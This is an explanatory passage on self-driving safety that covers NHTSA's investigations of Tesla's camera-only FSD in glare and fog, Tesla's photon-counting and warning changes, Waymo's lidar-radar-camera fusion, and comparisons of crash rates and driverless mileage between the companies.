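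The agency identified no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring a recall. It considered the hazard low because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. A rough calculation supports this if the driver behind is attentive. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds back is 63 m behind. If the Tesla loses 15 mph over two seconds, the gap shrinks by about 7 m in that time, then by another 7 m each second until the driver behind slows down. But a driver one second back who takes five seconds to notice would have less than 5 m left.

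NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. The Philadelphia Inquirer had mentioned at least one complaint of an injury, but the agency's final count lists none. NHTSA does not verify individual complaints, and its summary does not explain the difference.

Engineers can reduce false braking by improving perception or by raising the confidence threshold for braking. Better perception reduces both false braking and missed obstacles, because the network becomes more confident about real obstacles and less confident about shadows. Raising the threshold is easier, but it makes the car more likely to miss real obstacles. At a 90% threshold, the car in the example ignores the shadow, but it also ignores a real vehicle in glare that the network is only 80% sure about. In its other investigation, NHTSA has since asked Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false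 braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards.

### How a car should notice that it cannot see

When Tesla removed radar in 2021, it also introduced degradation detection, software meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor. In outline, it estimates from the images how badly glare, fog or dirt is affecting the view and shows an alert if the estimate passes a threshold, so that the driver can take over.

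The alert has to come early enough for the driver to stop. A car at 70 mph covers 31 m every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car needs about 117 m to stop, so a warning about a stationary obstacle has to come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would hit it. A warning one second before impact is practically useless, and a driver who has been looking at a phone needs longer than 3.7 seconds.

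The problem is hard to detect from the camera images alone. Mud on a lens leaves a patch that doesn't move with the scenery, but a vehicle hidden by glare may leave no trace, so the image can look much like an empty road. A strong radar echo from that spot would be a reason to suspect the cameras, though it could also be one of radar's false alarms.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in poor visibility (PE24031) on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes one crash in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian and another that involved a reported injury. The agency learned of these crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver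 assistance.

By 18 March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), says that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

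Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, though NHTSA did not say how many. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and alerted the driver too late or not at all. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Some reports also came late. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 under the order on 27 June 2024, seven months later. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, says that many Tesla crash reports arrived several months or more after the crash.

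However, nine crashes among millions of cars do not show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, or than the same system with radar would be. Those comparisons would require knowing how many miles were driven in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in clear weather.

### Tesla's updates and direct photon counting

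Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This could mean only that drivers would have been warned earlier, so the update might have prevented fewer than three. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detection system and the updated one, and in March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

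Tesla has also announced a change called "direct photon-counting," which is meant to give the neural network raw data from the camera sensor instead of a processed image. On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described it as a breakthrough that eliminates the problem of glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage.

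Processing an image for human viewing discards detail. If a sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and the processed image keeps 256, evenly spaced, every sixteen raw levels become one. A grey car ten raw levels darker than the haze around it can then disappear from the processed image while remaining in the raw data.

This could help with glare, as long as the sun has not pushed the pixels to their maximum. Beyond that point the raw data contains no detail either. Fog is harder because it weakens contrast before the light reaches the lens. By a standard approximation, a dark object at distance $d$ keeps a fraction

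$$C = e^{-3d/V}$$

of its contrast, where $V$ is the distance at which only 5% remains, the usual definition of visibility. If visibility is 100 m, a car 200 m away keeps just 0.25%. Finer brightness levels might preserve so small a difference, but random noise in the pixels can easily hide it.

Tesla has not published measurements of how well photon counting works on the road. The three-in-nine estimate covers only the update to degradation detection. NHTSA asked separately whether each car in the nine crashes had photon counting and whether it would have improved the outcome.

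### Cameras, warnings and drivers

These crashes could happen only if the cameras missed a hazard and the driver failed to compensate. A good warning to the driver might have prevented a crash even if the cameras performed no better.

The crashes are strong evidence that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. They are also evidence that its cameras and software can miss a vehicle in conditions that drivers meet fairly often. It is less certain that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar works in fog, dust and glare, so it would probably have detected many of the vehicles that FSD lost track of. A pedestrian reflects much less of the signal, so it is less clear that radar would have saved the person who died.

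NHTSA's investigation has shifted towards the system's warnings to drivers. In 2024 the agency described the problem as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. Since 2026 it has described the problem as a failure to detect when the system is degraded and warn the driver. Tesla could conceivably fix that with software, so a recall would not necessarily require putting radar back.

Drivers can often see fog or glare without an alert, and Tesla's rules require them to take over when FSD cannot cope. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) raised the possibility that drivers did not know they had to judge whether conditions were suitable. Tesla's publicity may have added to the confusion. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including its claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and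 Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions".

In 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla that a new feature might promote FSD to drowsy drivers, the people least able to supervise it.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had made one of its warnings less noticeable. In 2024 the company changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver looking away from the screen may miss the alert. Tesla may have had a reason for the change, such as too many false alerts. NHTSA requested any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to respond.

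### The "Radar Saves Us" request

In the July letter, NHTSA also asked its most direct questions so far about the removal of radar. During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla had given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA said the document appeared relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for related emails, test records and technical reports.

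The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* speculated that it "almost certainly" shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but acknowledged that outsiders don't know what it contains. The title would fit a proposal, a summary of old test results or an argument that Tesla later rejected equally well.

Another NHTSA request, which could be more useful for judging the change, was for any tests Tesla ran in poor visibility before or after it switched to cameras alone, and for comparisons between versions of the system. NHTSA also asked how far away the sensors can detect and identify objects in fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla tested the same software with and without radar, the results would provide the comparison that Karpathy's talk lacked.

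The public may not see Tesla's answers to NHTSA. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first response secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could exploit them and "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. NHTSA withheld one of Tesla's later responses in full, according to the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

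Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the tests before and after the change. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. As of early December, no answers, recall or decision in the case had been made public.

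## Why does Waymo use lidar, and what do the driving records show?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts Musk's point that people drive with just their eyes. In a talk that CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) reported in August, he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for matching human drivers or building a driver-assistance product. But he said that for driverless cars meant to be much safer than people, "weak sensing" causes safety gains to level off "way too early".

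### Why safety might level off

According to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Dolgov said that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the one before. A company can pick the technology that improves fastest at first, assume the progress will continue, and get stuck before its cars are safe enough to drive alone.

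A simple model with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the cameras record too little for any software to work with in 10 of every million difficult situations, and lidar and radar cover 99% of those cases.

| Software failures per million | Total failures, cameras only | Total failures, all three sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,000.1 |
| 100 | 110 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.1 |
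| 1 | 11 | 1.1 |

In the first rows, the two cars are almost equally good, and the camera-only car is cheaper. By the last row, the camera-only car fails ten times as often as the other car, and better software can hardly improve it.

The argument depends on how often cameras record too little information, for which Dolgov gave no figure, and on what the car does when that happens. A camera-only taxi can slow down in fog or stay parked, which loses its owner business but doesn't endanger anyone. Tesla already limits its night-time service in Austin.

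### How Waymo combines its sensors

Dolgov's main example was a dust storm in Phoenix, where the lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside while the camera image showed almost nothing. He also showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. TechRadar reported that another Waymo used its other sensors to drive back to the depot after a tree branch caught in its wipers and blocked a camera. Waymo chose these cases, so they show that lidar sometimes detects what cameras miss, but not how often.

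Each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw readings into features. The system fuses these features into a single view of the surroundings. In the dust storm, the camera's features would contain very little, and the lidar's would contain a person-sized cluster of points. A network trained on both can learn that a brown, blurry image is poor evidence of an empty road. This is how Waymo's design handles the sensor disagreements that Musk considers dangerous.

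Waymo has been cutting the number of sensors without giving up any of the three kinds. Its 2024 announcement of the sixth-generation system gave these counts:

| Generation | Cameras | Lidars | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Sixth | 13 | 4 | 6 |

Nearly all the savings came from cameras. Waymo (2026) says it needs fewer of its new 17-megapixel cameras to cover the same surroundings. Waymo uses short-range lidars to add accurate distances to the camera images, for example when a cyclist is close by or someone opens a car door. The cars also clean their own sensors and have microphones to detect sirens.

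In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, published Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The first lesson is that cameras aren't enough. The second is a defense of detailed maps, which Karpathy had called unscalable. Waymo treats the map as one more input, a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility, and updates it automatically as its cars drive. The last lesson is that upgrading a driver-assistance system to full autonomy is a "false summit", because a system matures only once nobody is there to correct it. This objection to Tesla's whole plan would apply even if Tesla fitted lidar.

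### Tesla's replies and the price of lidar

Waymo's cars now carry passengers on a growing network of freeways, which weakens Musk's claim that conflicting sensors kept them off highways. Musk has also said that Waymo "never had a chance" against Tesla.

Musk's argument about cost has held up better. On an earnings call in April 2025, he estimated that a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo. The gap seems to be narrowing. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo, including the car, will soon cost about $60,000, still twice the Cybercab's price. Over 200,000 miles, the extra $30,000 would add 15 cents a mile, which is small compared with a typical fare but enough to matter in a price war between taxi companies.

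Lidar accounts for a shrinking share of this cost. The spinning units on early self-driving cars cost around $75,000 each. In late 2024, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai said it would sell its next model for carmakers at under $200. The prices aren't directly comparable, because a forward-facing unit for a family car is much simpler than the lidar on a Waymo's roof. But Waymo says that cheap lidar in consumer cars has helped bring its costs down.

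Some carmakers have dropped lidar while others have added it. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng dropped it from new models starting in late 2024, and Volvo removed it from the EX90 for the 2026 model year. Rivian announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar to its R2. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, sells three levels of driver assistance, and only the upper two have lidar. But BYD's cheapest version still has radar and ultrasonic sensors, so Tesla's use of cameras alone is unusual even among companies that have decided against lidar. All these systems also have a driver to supervise them, and Dolgov accepts cameras for that use.

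### How far the two companies have driven

In August 2026 Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* compared 220 million driverless miles for Waymo with 380,000 for Tesla. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) shows that the Waymo figure ran only to the end of March, while the Tesla figure ran to July. Both totals have since grown.

| Date | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | 271.3 million | |
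| Late July | | 380,000 without a safety monitor |
| 3 September | | Over 1 million without a safety monitor |
| Late October | Over 300 million | |
| 2 December | | Over 10 million "autonomous" |

Waymo's October figure comes from Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as reported in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, which is roughly 550,000 a day.

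Tesla announced its September total at a Cybercab event in Austin (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The December figure is harder to interpret because, as Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla didn't say whether it includes miles driven with a human supervisor or during testing. If all of the increase since September was driverless, the fleet averaged about 100,000 miles a day. That is possible, since Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 cars, each of which would have needed to drive about 77 miles a day. But in the six weeks before the September event, the fleet added only about 14,000 driverless miles a day, so its daily mileage would have had to rise about sevenfold.

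NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated Tesla's fleet at 1,000 cars in October. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) gives city figures from Bloomberg that add up to at least 3,600 cars for Waymo. Tesla is therefore much closer to Waymo in fleet size than in driverless experience.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The latest figures cover the 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026.

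| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which works out to about 3 instead of 58. Given chance variation, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure.

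Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. It counts crashes regardless of fault, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

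Waymo's employees carry out this analysis, which is a reason for caution, but anyone can download the data and check it. They published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) assessed Waymo's record independently in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS. They read the description of each reported crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives results by city, ranging from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix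 to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's injury figures probably look a little better because its taxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to get hurt. In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Empty miles can't explain the airbag figures, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

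### What Tesla's record can show so far

In July, Tesla's AI chief said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla didn't define "notable", but even if it means no injuries, the distance is too short to show much about safety.

If a kind of crash happens at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

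$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 380,000 miles, this rules out only rates above one crash in about 127,000 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have one injury crash in about 308,000 miles. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have had a 29% chance of covering Tesla's distance without an injury crash, and a 94% chance of covering it without a serious one. The human drivers have 0.17 serious crashes per million miles, so Tesla would need almost 18 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower.

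Deaths are even rarer. The US rate in 2023 was 1.26 per 100 million miles, so proving a lower rate takes about 240 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven further than that, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. One death raises the required distance to about 376 million miles, and two raise it to about 500 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

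Few crashes have been reported on Tesla's side, and most were minor. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. NHTSA said the next day that it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The car had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 5 mph. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). Without the Cybercab's mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate.

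Electrek estimates that Tesla's robotaxis as a whole crash at about three times the human rate, even with safety monitors in the cars, but doesn't explain the calculation. The result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. The IIHS researchers judged only 22% of the driverless industry's reported crashes serious enough for a person to tell the police. If Electrek counted every reported crash, however minor, and Tesla's crashes are like the rest of the industry's, the rate would fall to about two-thirds of the human one. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) argues that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than miles driven, and counts five reports in which a remote operator had intervened. Tesla could settle much of this by publishing clearly defined driverless mileage every month. IIHS says Waymo is the only company that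 volunteers such figures.

### Failures that lidar does not prevent

Waymo's recalls show that its cars can make mistakes even when their sensors work. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. In May 2024, a Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. Waymo recalled its software after both incidents, and again in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

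Lidar easily detects trucks, poles and buses, but in these cases the software misjudged how something would move, how much it mattered or what the law required. Tesla's robotaxis face a similar complaint. NHTSA is reviewing a petition, with three videos as evidence, that alleges they speed in active school zones. Lidar would not help there, because reading a speed-limit sign takes a camera.

Lidar also does not guarantee that a car will avoid a small animal. In October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) said such incidents had added to public concern despite the company's safety figures. CBT News also wrote in 2026 of a "string of recent recalls".

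Other drivers cause many of the crashes that remain, and better sensors can do little to prevent some of these, such as a car being rear-ended at a red light. Teoh and his co-authors found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

### Would Waymo be worse without lidar?

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its whole system works, but it doesn't show how much lidar contributes. Waymo also has detailed maps, remote staff who respond to its cars' requests for help, and a separate safety program that checks every planned path before the car follows it. Waymo started in 2009 and has carried the public without drivers since 2020, while Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025. The two companies' services also differ in their cities, roads, speeds and onboard computers.

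Lidar was not enough to make Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, a success. Its cars had lidar, radar and cameras, and in October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai said that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This is more relevant than any comparison with Tesla, because the same company did the work with the same data. But Waymo gave no numbers, and better visibility doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. A camera network that Waymo built to work alongside lidar may also be weaker on its own than one Tesla has spent years developing to work without it. To measure the difference in safety, Waymo would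 have to put comparable effort into developing a camera-only version, then run both versions through the same simulated drives and count the collisions.
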